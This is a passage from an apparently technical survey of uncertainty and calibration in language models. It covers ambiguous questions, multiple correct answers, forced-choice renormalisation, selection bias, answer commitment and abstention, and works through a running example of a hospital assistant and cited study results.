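The terms also change meaning between papers. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, study the aleatoric uncertainty that arises when a question has several readings, and leave out clear questions with several right answers. Tomov and colleagues focus on the aleatoric uncertainty that arises when a question has several right answers, and leave out questions that a clarification would settle.

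### Two readings of one question

In the alarm example, suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.6 that the nurse means the fire alarm and 0.4 that she means the alarm on the medicine fridge. It has good records for the fire alarm, so its date for that alarm would be right with probability 0.9. Its date for the fridge alarm would be right with probability 0.5. It assumes the nurse means the fire alarm and answers "3 March".

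The probability that this is right on the chosen reading is 0.9. The probability that it is right as the nurse meant it is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.54,$$

assuming that 3 March is not also the right date for the fridge alarm. The assistant could truthfully report 60% (that she means the fire alarm), 90% (that the fire alarm's date is right) or 54% (that she has the date she wanted). "How confident are you?" has no single answer until someone fixes which of these statements the number is about.

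The choice affects the decision. If a wrong date loses three times what a right one gains (λ = 3), the threshold for passing on an answer is 0.75. A program that reads "90%" passes the answer on, calculating an expected gain of 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points. If the answer is judged by what the nurse meant, the average result is 0.54 − 3 × 0.46 = −0.84 points.

The most likely reading of a question isn't always the best one to answer. Here it is, because a date for the fire alarm would be what the nurse wanted with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, compared with 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for the fridge alarm. If the two accuracies were swapped, the probabilities would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for the fire alarm and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the fridge alarm, so the assistant should answer about the fridge alarm even though the nurse is less likely to have meant it.

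Calibration also depends on which reading graders use. Over many questions like this one, reports of 90% would be perfectly calibrated if graders marked the answers on the reading the assistant chose, but 36 points too high if they marked them on what the askers meant. Researchers use different rules for marking answers to ambiguous questions. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, accept an answer that matches any of the listed right answers. Goloburda and colleagues count every direct answer to their ambiguous questions as wrong and accept only a request for clarification. "3 March" could be right under the first rule and wrong under the second. Neither rule would yield the 54%, because that requires a record of what each asker meant.

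### Several right answers make the spread misleading

Many methods measure a language model's uncertainty by how much its sampled answers vary. *Semantic entropy*, for example, groups answers that mean the same thing and computes the *entropy* of the groups. Entropy is zero if every answer falls in one group and highest if the answers are spread evenly over many.

Tomov and colleagues show why this works when only one answer is right. If a model spreads its answers evenly over three hormones when someone asks which one is lacking in type 1 diabetes, it can't be giving insulin more than a third of the probability. A wide spread then guarantees that the model gives the right answer a low probability. With several right answers, the guarantee disappears. The authors write $p^*$ for the true distribution of answers and $p$ for the model's, and split the total uncertainty into

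$$\underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

where $H$ is entropy and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

For the fire triangle, they put $p^*$ at 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that gives each a third has an epistemic term of only 0.004, while one that gives a third each to insulin and two wrong hormones has an epistemic term of 1.10. The spread of answers is identical in both cases, so no calculation based on the spread alone can distinguish them.

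They tested this on three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, each in two versions. To get a true distribution for every question, they counted how often each right answer appears with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia. This gave two sets, of 468 and 2,553 questions. The score was the chance that a method correctly ranks two questions by their epistemic term, with 0.5 for guessing. On ordinary trivia questions with one answer, semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91. It fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on the smaller set and to between 0.57 and 0.67 on the larger. Comparing the three models did no better, and neither did classifiers trained on the models' internal activations, which reached 0.65 at most. On the most ambiguous questions, some methods ranked the questions the wrong way round.

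However, a model can have a high epistemic term without ever being wrong. One that answers "heat" 98% of the time and "fuel" or "oxygen" the rest is always right, but its epistemic term is 1.9, higher than that of the model guessing among hormones. The experiment therefore shows that the methods fail to predict how closely a model matches the frequencies in Wikipedia, but a hospital would care more about whether they predict wrong answers.

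Goloburda and colleagues tested that directly with 539 sets of three related questions, which GPT-5 wrote and people checked. One question in each set had a single right answer, another accepted any of several (such as either of the two main factions in the English Civil War), and the third lacked a detail needed to answer it. They applied 16 methods to five models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. The scores below show how well each method picks out the answers to reject, averaged over the models. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.

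| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Probability of the answer's text | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

When several answers were right, semantic entropy lost about a quarter of its predictive value, but it still did far better than the near-random results Tomov and colleagues reported. Verbal confidence lost more than half on average, though it stayed competitive for GPT-4.1 and collapsed for Llama-3.3-70B.

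If a question has four equally good answers and a model knows all of them, it assigns the text of each a probability of about 25%, even though any of them would be right. The 25% is the probability of choosing that answer, and treating it as the probability that the answer is acceptable makes the model look underconfident.

### Settling on one reading hides the ambiguity

Questions with several readings can cause the opposite error. A model that always takes "the alarm" to mean the fire alarm will give the same date every time and assign it a high probability, so a method that measures the spread of answers will find little uncertainty. This is consistent with an older comparison in *MAQA* (2024), in which questions with several right answers hurt the uncertainty methods much more than ambiguous questions did, apparently because most ambiguous questions still seem to have a single answer.

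In Goloburda and colleagues' experiment, the models almost never asked for clarification. They answered one reading of the question, and the measured uncertainty was lower than for questions they had answered wrongly. The paper concludes that ambiguity "deflates" uncertainty estimates. That claim is a little stronger than the evidence supports, because the comparison doesn't establish that uncertainty was lower than on clear questions the models got right. Still, the result shows that a hospital using these measures to catch mistakes would miss many answers to ambiguous questions. The experiment left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and might identify the second reading in those steps.

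Confidence can also stay high when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. Researchers tested this on 500 medical exam questions by adding phrases that made the clinical picture sound uncertain, or by deleting the correct option so that the model had to notice and abstain. Accuracy fell, but confidence did not fall to match, and confident errors became much more common. Some models kept choosing wrong options with high confidence when no correct one was left. But deleting an option hides the answer rather than a fact about the patient, and having to pick from a fixed list also affects confidence.

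Su and Cardie (2026), as reported by Tang and colleagues, found that language models often identify a question as ambiguous when asked whether it is, but answer it anyway in ordinary use.

### Adding a signal for ambiguity

If a measure of uncertainty means different things on clear and ambiguous questions, knowing whether a question is ambiguous should help in interpreting the measure. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested this idea on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a small network to estimate the probability that a question was ambiguous, and used that estimate to adjust their predictions of whether a model's answer was wrong.

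One of their examples is "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" The accepted answers are 256, the total, and 21, the point where the game stops getting harder. The predicted chance of error was 73.8% from semantic entropy alone and 0.0% with the estimate of ambiguity added. For "How many lines are there in a sonnet?", which has one answer, the adjusted prediction was 1.2%. Either Pac-Man answer is right under their marking rule, so the 0.0% prediction makes sense, but it would be badly wrong for someone who wanted the total and got 21.

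The improvement held across their models and question sets. On AmbigQA, a set of real search questions, the score for Qwen3-14B with semantic entropy rose from 0.42 to 0.51, on the same scale as the table above. With all six uncertainty measures combined, the score rose only from 0.56 to 0.57. The network detected ambiguous questions only moderately well, with an AUROC of about 0.7 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on the trivia set.

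It is doubtful that the whole gain comes from knowing about ambiguity. On the trivia questions, the weakest of the six measures improved from 0.20 to 0.57 with the network's estimate of ambiguity, but stayed at 0.20 when the researchers supplied the ambiguity labels themselves. If ambiguity were what mattered, the labels should have helped too. The authors suggest that a graded estimate carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The network may also have picked up other signs that an answer was wrong. (The trivia labels came from another language model, so they contain errors as well.)

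Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, looked for a representation of ambiguity in a model's internal activations. They gave the model pairs of sentences, one ambiguous and one rewritten to be clear. They then subtracted the average activations for the clear sentences from the average for the ambiguous ones, which gave them a direction in the space of activations. By adding some of that direction to the activations as the model ran, they could *steer* it towards treating its input as ambiguous.

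In Llama-3.3-70B, steering changed the model's judgements of ambiguity more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones, but the effect was weak. Steering could also make the model see ambiguity where there was none. The model had correctly found nothing ambiguous in a question about when the current Dalai Lama was born, but when steered, it called the phrase slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title.

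The effect on calibration was modest too, as the table shows for the same model on AmbigQA. The error is a version of ECE that doesn't depend on bins, and the confidence is the average probability of the words in the answer. *Fine-tuning* means further training, here of a small set of added weights.

| Version of the model | Calibration error | Word overlap with the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
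| Original | 0.543 | 0.554 |
| Steered towards ambiguity | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.628 |
| Fine-tuning guided by random directions | 0.136 | 0.614 |
| Fine-tuning guided by the ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

Ordinary fine-tuning achieved about nine tenths of the total reduction in error. Adding the ambiguity directions reduced error slightly further but made answers slightly worse. The ambiguity directions worked better than random ones, so they carry some useful information, but Nikas and colleagues caution that these directions may not represent ambiguity itself. Gains for verbal confidence were generally smaller.

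### When asking is worth it

We can calculate the value of a clarifying question from the same quantities. If the nurse says which alarm she means, the assistant's answer will be right with probability 0.9 or 0.5, depending on the alarm, and the assistant can then decide whether to answer or abstain. Averaging over the two readings gives the expected score for asking first.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Best score without asking | Score after asking | Gain from asking |
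|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0 (abstain) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0 (abstain) | 0 | 0 |

The assistant should ask the nurse when the gain is larger than the trouble of asking. With λ = 9 there is no gain, because confidence in even the fire alarm date only just reaches the threshold of 0.9. If the question were clear and the 54% came from poor records, looking up the date might help, but asking the nurse would not.

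To use this calculation, a system has to notice the possible readings and estimate how likely each one is. Nahum and colleagues ask a language model to write clarified versions of a question, group the versions that mean the same thing, and estimate a probability for each group. They measure ambiguity as the entropy of these probabilities. In "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", for instance, the American note is a more likely reading than the Canadian or Australian one, so the question is less ambiguous than it would be if all three were equally likely.

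Earlier methods also had the model answer each clarified version and then compared the answers. Nahum and colleagues argue that this mixes the model's ignorance into the measure of ambiguity. A model that knows little may give the same guess for every reading, which hides the ambiguity, or give different answers to two wordings of one reading, which exaggerates it. They tested the method with and without the answers on three sets of questions, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.2-90B. Leaving out the answers raised the average AUROC for detecting ambiguity from 0.61 to 0.63 and cut generated text by a factor of 4 to 26. The models generally did worse when simply asked how ambiguous a question was. At an AUROC of 0.63, a system would still ask many unnecessary clarifying questions and miss many it should ask.

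When deciding whether to ask which reading the user means, a system should consider whether the readings lead to different answers. Nahum and colleagues give the example of the world's tallest building, which may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. If it is, asking which measure the user means won't change the answer. They argue that the difference may still matter later in the conversation, which is a good reason to record the reading but not necessarily to interrupt the user.

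Tang and colleagues keep the answers, because they want to know which readings a particular model can handle. The model lists possible answers and writes a clarified question to fit each one. It then answers the clarified questions several times, and the method keeps only the answers that the model reliably gives again. The system should abstain if no answers remain, answer if one does, and ask for clarification if several do. In tests on four models, including GPT-5.5, this method chose between the three actions better overall than prompting the models to choose directly. Explaining the rule in the prompt brought little consistent improvement.

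The alarm example shows a weakness in the rule. An assistant that has never heard of the fridge alarm finds only one answer, so under the rule it answers, even though the nurse means the fridge alarm 40% of the time. Tang and colleagues count answering as the right action in such a case, since the model has no alternative. That is reasonable as a test of the model, but a nurse who meant the fridge alarm still gets the wrong date. Someone who knows both alarms would have to catch the problem, for example by checking a sample of the assistant's answers against what people had wanted.

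### One number, a range or a question

A single number is enough to decide whether to answer or abstain. The 54% already takes both readings into account, and anyone can compare it with a threshold and check its calibration against what askers meant. But it doesn't show what to do next. The assistant could report 54% because the question is unclear or because its records are poor, and it should ask the nurse only in the first case. Goloburda and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the sources of uncertainty separately.

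The 54% also depends on the 0.6, which may be little more than a guess. If the assistant can say only that the probability that the nurse means the fire alarm is between 0.3 and 0.8, the probability that she wanted "3 March" is between 0.27 and 0.72. Such ranges are called *imprecise probabilities*. Without a better estimate, a reader with a threshold of 0.2 can act on the answer and a reader with a threshold of 0.75 can abstain. A reader with a threshold of 0.5 has reason to find out more, because 0.5 falls inside the range.

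The case for using a range of probabilities instead of a single one goes back to a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think the probability of black is below one third. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think the probability of black is above one third. No single probability fits both choices. Defenders of ranges think these people are responding sensibly to how little they know about the black balls. Critics think they are making a mistake, because someone who sticks to any one probability can avoid the inconsistency.

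Ranges are harder to check than single numbers. A range from 0% to 100% is always correct but useless, so a good score has to reward narrow ranges without rewarding false precision. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed in 2012 that no single-number score makes the honest range strictly the best one to report, as the Brier score does for probabilities. Ranges also need an extra rule for cases where the threshold for acting falls inside them, such as acting only if the lower end is high enough. Researchers have begun to test *credal* models, which work with sets of probabilities, on ambiguous questions. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses the questions of Tomov and colleagues, along with texts that human annotators labelled differently from one another. The ambiguity of each question or text is measured from one estimated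 distribution of answers or labels, which isn't enough by itself to determine how wide a range should be.

Asking the nurse what she meant removes the need to guess, and at λ = 1 it is worth more than any improvement in how the assistant reports its 54%. But the question takes up her time, and an agent working alone overnight may have nobody to ask. A system that asks about every possible second reading would also soon annoy its users.

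When a person will read the answer, the assistant can often get most of the benefit of a clarifying question without asking one. It can write "The last fire alarm test was on 3 March (90% sure). If you meant the fridge alarm, I'm less sure of the date." The nurse knows which alarm she meant, so she can use the 90% directly or ask again. A program that receives only the date and a confidence field can't do either, so the confidence field should say 54%.

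## How having to choose changes the confidence that is reported

The assistant that found two alarm dates could add a sentence about the fridge alarm, but many systems can't do that. A program that sends a hospital's repair reports to a plumbing, electrical, heating or lift team has to pick one of the four and can't decline, which researchers call a *forced choice*. The confidence the program reports can then be higher than its evidence supports, even if it estimated every probability correctly before choosing.

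### Sharing out the probability among the listed options

Suppose a nurse reports a scratching noise above the ceiling. The system gives 0.3 to heating (it could be a loose duct), 0.1 each to plumbing, electrical and lifts, and 0.4 to none of these, because it could be mice. The four teams on the list hold 0.6 of the probability between them. If the reported probabilities have to add up to 1, the system divides each by 0.6, and heating rises from 0.3 to

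$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.1+0.1+0.1} = 0.5.$$

This step is called *renormalising*. The 0.5 is correct as a conditional probability, because half of the similar reports that belong to one of the four teams belong to heating. But the overall probability that heating is the right team is 0.3, so 0.5 is 20 percentage points too high. A manager with λ = 1 has a threshold of 0.5, so she sends the heating engineer and expects to break even. She actually loses 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average.

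Renormalising can also put cases in the wrong order. Suppose a dripping radiator gets 0.45 for plumbing, 0.35 for heating, 0.1 for each of the other teams on the list and nothing for teams off it. Its top option stays at 0.45, below the 0.5 for the scratching noise, although the system is much more likely to be right about the radiator. Someone who sees only the 0.5 and the 0.45 can't correct the order without knowing how much probability the list covered in each case. For the scratching noise it covered 0.6, and multiplying 0.5 by 0.6 gives back the original 0.3.

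Software that works like the repair program is already on sale. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three *decision models*, which take a list of options and return probabilities that sum to 1: Jev (one of the systems Brom audited), Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions. When exactly one option was right, the ECE was between 1 and 14 percentage points. When none was right, Jev and Liquid d1 still answered every time, with an average confidence between 0.49 and 0.87. When Munot removed the top-rated right option from lists with several right options, the probability of the next right option rose to roughly what renormalising predicts, differing on average by 0.01 to 0.13.

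Requiring probabilities to total 1 causes a different problem when several options are right, because one can gain probability only if others lose it. Munot gave the models lists of five identical copies of a right option, which should get 0.20 each. The gap between the highest and lowest probabilities averaged 17 to 79 points, and Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions picked the first copy in 76% to 98% of their answers. A low probability in such a list may therefore reflect an option's position rather than the model's doubts about it.

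Renormalising can also correct overconfidence when the original probabilities add up to more than 1. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the example of a model that knows nothing about a man named Kang Ji-hwan. Asked separately, it might be 60% confident that he was born in 1980 and 60% confident that he was born in 1990. He can't have been born in both years, and dividing by the total of 1.2 lowers each figure to 50%. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions, its total confidence across ten candidate answers tended to be higher on questions it had got wrong.

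DINCo has the model write its own alternative answers, rates each answer separately and divides the confidence in each by the total. If the total is below 1, it leaves the confidence unchanged, so it would not turn the 0.3 for heating into 0.5. It then averages the result with the agreement among sampled answers. Compared with the best existing method, DINCo lowered ECE by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and by 0.092 on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions. Some of that gain may come from the averaging rather than the division.

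A simpler approach is to ask the model for probabilities that sum to 1 across its candidate answers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes earlier work in which this lowered both ECE and the Brier score on several sets of questions with a limited range of possible answers. But both scores got worse for Qwen3-4B on a set of olympiad problems, where the right answer may not have been among the model's candidates.

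### Picking the highest of several uncertain estimates

Confidence can be too high even when the list is complete. Suppose a report is equally likely to belong to the heating team or the plumbing team. Because of random error, the system gives heating 0.6 and plumbing 0.4 half the time, and the reverse the other half. The estimates are unbiased, since each team gets 0.5 on average. But the system picks the team with the higher estimate, so it always reports 0.6 and is right only half the time.

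The gap comes from selection, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its error is in its favour. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The gap grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally likely and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, the chosen option's estimate is too high by an average of 1.7 points with two options, 3.1 with four and 4.6 with ten.

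The remedy is to *shrink* each estimate towards the prior, the probability an option would have before the system looked at the case:

$$\text{report} = \text{prior} + k\,(\text{estimate} - \text{prior}), \qquad k = \frac{\text{variance of the true probabilities}}{\text{variance of the true probabilities} + \text{variance of the errors}}.$$

In the example, the true probability is always 0.5, so it has no variance, $k$ is 0, and the system should report 0.5 every time. If heating's true probability were instead 0.6 for half the reports and 0.4 for the other half, with the same errors of 0.1, the true probability and the errors would each have a variance of 0.01, so $k$ would be 0.5.

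| Estimate for the chosen team | Share of reports | How often it is right | After shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Half | 60% | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | Half | 50% | 0.5 |

Shrinking closes the gap because it replaces each estimate with the average true probability of the cases that got that estimate. The system picks a team using only the estimates, so after shrinking, knowing that a team was picked gives no further reason to lower its estimate. Shrinking doesn't change the choice of team or the accuracy here.

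Developers often use a similar correction called *temperature scaling*. They divide the model's scores for the options by a constant, fitted to past cases, before converting them into probabilities. The formula is the same as for sampling temperature, but it is applied to recorded scores, so the answers don't change. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that the best constant for Google's Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions was 3.3, which turns a probability of 99% into 80%. After scaling, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.09. Selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large correction, since a model's raw probabilities can be too extreme before it picks anything.

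A system could also estimate again the probability that the chosen option is correct. If the new errors were independent of the old ones, the second estimate for the chosen team would be 0.6 or 0.4 equally often, and would average the correct 0.5. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Seeing which option it chose may also raise the model's second estimate.

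### Commitment to an earlier answer

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence changes when it sees its own earlier answer. The model first answered a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of a town in Thailand is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers measured its confidence from token probabilities instead of asking it to state a number. A second prompt then asked for a final answer and either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx".

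The second prompt also gave advice supposedly from another language model. This adviser agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and the prompt stated its accuracy as a figure between 50% and 100%. Combining these variations gave 36 conditions, and Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each. Such an experiment is impossible with people because they remember what they chose.

Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the model received no advice, it never changed its answer. Its confidence in the first answer was 21 points higher than the available information justified when that answer was visible, and almost exactly right when it was hidden. Showing the model its first answer therefore made its confidence less calibrated, because it raised the confidence without making the answer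 more likely to be correct.

| Model | Fall in changes of mind when the answer was visible | Rise in confidence when the answer was visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19 points | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17 points | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 15 points | 0.14 |
| o1-preview | 25 points | Not available |

The rise in confidence is an average over all kinds of advice. OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for o1-preview, and the researchers gave that model only 150 questions per condition. Some of o1-preview's reluctance to change its answer may also be sensible, because it reasons before it answers, and its earlier answer may be evidence of reasoning that is no longer available to it. This explanation doesn't apply to Gemma, which answered without written reasoning.

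The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. To check whether the model was just copying its first answer, they asked it which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma 3 12B changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its own correct answer. Text in the prompt might also outweigh knowledge from training, so they invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt. The model still changed its mind about half as often when it could see its first answer as when it couldn't (17.2% against 33.2%).

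In another test, the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model of similar size. The effect disappeared, and the model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model favours an answer because it is its own. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and the main experiment did not say this about the model's own answer. However, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar difference between a model's own answers and a user's.

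Advice that disagreed caused the opposite error. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63,$$

and it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as the rule justifies. In this example, that would take it down to 0.37 and make it switch. When the answer was visible, commitment offset much of the overreaction, and final confidence was only 9 points too high. A small error can therefore be the sum of two large ones that happen to cancel.

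Kumaran and colleagues compare the result with a 2007 experiment by Mehrdad Jazayeri and Anthony Movshon, in which people watched a field of moving dots, chose between two directions, and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned heavily towards the side they had chosen. Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli explained this with a model of someone who commits to a choice and stops keeping track of the alternatives. That saves effort and keeps later judgements consistent, but makes them less accurate. Language models behave similarly, but the experiments on Gemma and GPT-4o don't show that the same process is responsible.

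### Adding wrong options

The options on a list can also affect calibration. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, had nine models answer factual questions freely and state their confidence, then answer the same questions by choosing between the right answer and three *distractors* (plausible wrong answers). The idea came from research that found people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

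| Model and question set | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, four options | ECE, free answer | ECE, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA (hard) | 35% | 73% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SimpleQA (hard) | 8% | 47% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA (easy) | 90% | 96% | 0.071 | 0.083 |

GPT-4o's calibration error on SimpleQA fell sharply mainly because the list of options included the right answer, which raised its accuracy by 38 points and brought it closer to its stated confidence. That confidence averaged about 80% on free answers, if the error there was all overconfidence, and at most 77% with four options. The drop in error doesn't show that the distractors made the model more cautious, since distractors without the right answer could not have raised accuracy in this way.

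On the easy questions, GPT-4o's ECE rose slightly. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated its confidence, but that can't be the whole explanation. The model was right on 95.6% of the questions and confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 4.4 of the 8.3 points of error, and the rest must be underconfidence.

### Adding a way out

If forced choice raises confidence, letting the system decline is an obvious remedy, but it can lower accuracy. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The models had to say whether a conclusion was true or false given some statements. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, they chose it 34.5% of the time, although every conclusion was either true or false, and accuracy fell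 by an average of 19.8 points. On ordinary questions with four options, adding "Unknown" made little difference.

When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions for which they had chosen it, compared with 50% for guessing. Renaming the option "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed how often the models chose it by at most 6.2 points, and one model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the form of abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty.

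The reported figures suggest that the abstentions carry some information. The models answered 65.5% of the questions and got 59.5% of all the questions right, so about 91% of their answers were correct. When they had to answer everything, they were right 79% of the time overall and 66% of the time on the questions they had skipped. The accuracy measure counts an abstention as an error, so any abstention looks like a loss. At λ = 2, answering a question with a 66% chance of being right is worth slightly less than abstaining.

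The result with random words also has a plausible explanation other than imitation. Both sets of logic questions use "Unknown" as a standard label for conclusions that the statements don't settle, and a third option after "true" and "false" could easily suggest that meaning whatever it is called. Still, the models' written reasoning supports part of the paper's argument. In 40.6% of the abstentions, the model reached the correct label in its reasoning before choosing "Unknown". An organisation that adds such an option therefore can't assume that every "Unknown" reflects low confidence.

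Researchers who want to measure confidence separately from willingness to answer sometimes prefer a forced choice. For example, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) takes its main measure from a round with no option to abstain.

### When no listed option is right

Models tend to choose "none of the above" too rarely when it is the right answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported this for a 52-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy and calibration worsened when "none of the above" replaced the last option. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) replaced the correct answer with the phrase. Apart from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, no model chose it more than 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o still failed on over 31% of the questions. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), further training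 helped only partly, with accuracy on such questions reaching 57.7%.

Newer models do better, though not perfectly. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions. Models could pick one of the remaining options or abstain, and the scoring gave 4 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. To separate this failure from ignorance, the researchers looked at questions that each model had solved in every run when the right answer was present. The table shows how often the models picked a wrong option on those questions, first with only the scoring in the prompt and then with an added instruction to abstain if no option was right.

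| Model | Accuracy with the right answer listed | Wrong picks, scoring only | Wrong picks, explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 96.2% | 31.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 23.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 96.5% | 21.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1% | 23.4% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 41.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |

With the explicit instruction, GPT-5 picked a wrong option on 10.2% of the questions it had reliably solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 19.4%. Both were more than 96% accurate on the original lists.

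A model that works out an answer and doesn't find it on the list has to decide whether it made a mistake or the list is faulty. Exam questions nearly always include the right answer, so it is often reasonable for the model to doubt its own answer. In terms of the repair example, the model behaves as if "none of these" had a probability near zero. The explicit instruction makes a faulty list more plausible, which may be why it helped so much.

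Changing the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points had almost no effect, but this was a mild test. If a right answer earns 4 points, the threshold for picking an option is an 11% chance that it's right with the smallest penalty and a 33% chance with the largest. A model that gave an option a 40% chance should pick it in either case. The experiment also recorded only choices, so it doesn't show whether the models would have reported low confidence in their wrong picks.

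### When forcing a choice helps

Forced choice did very well in a study of *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) gave oracles the activations of models trained to keep a word secret and asked them to name the word. In one method, the oracle answered in free text. In the forced-choice method, the researchers calculated the probability the oracle gave to each of 20 candidate words and renormalised over those. They ran 6,000 trials with each method on each of four oracles. The free-text confidence below is the probability of the answer's text.

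| Oracle | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, forced choice | ECE, free text | ECE, forced choice | AUROC, free text | AUROC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.255 | 0.078 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.151 | 0.131 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Forced choice was more accurate on every oracle, had the best discrimination of the methods tested, and was fairly well calibrated without any rescaling. At least one free-text method had a lower ECE on each oracle, but a low ECE is easier to get without good discrimination. On Qwen3-8B, the agreement among 20 sampled answers had an ECE of 0.057 and a Brier score of 0.163, while forced choice had a Brier score of 0.100. When the oracles wrote their confidence as a number, the ECE was between 0.56 and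 0.78.

The free-text errors explain the improvement. In almost every wrong answer, the oracle gave a word outside the 20 candidates, such as "secret" or "password", often taken from the question. Such words take up probability that could have gone to the hidden word, an effect called *surface form competition*. Suppose an oracle gives 0.15 to "blue", 0.05 to the other 19 candidates together and 0.80 to words like "secret". Renormalising over the 20 candidates raises "blue" to 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. The repair program's discarded 0.4 was the probability that the job belonged to another team, but the discarded 0.80 here was never the probability that the hidden word was something else.

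The list also contained the right word in every trial. In general, suppose the right answer is on the list in a share $r$ of cases, and the system's confidence $c$ is calibrated for those cases and no lower for the rest. Of the answers it gives at confidence $c$, a share $rc$ is then right, so the system is overconfident by

$$c - rc = c(1-r).$$

If a system reports 90% confidence on the assumption that the right answer is on the list, reading that figure as the overall chance of being right overstates it by 4.5 points when the list omits the right answer in one case in twenty, and by 36 points when it does so in four cases in ten. Forcing a choice therefore helps when the list is nearly always complete and a system answering freely would assign probability to answers that could not be right. It harms calibration when the right answer is often missing and the reader overlooks the assumption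 that it is listed.

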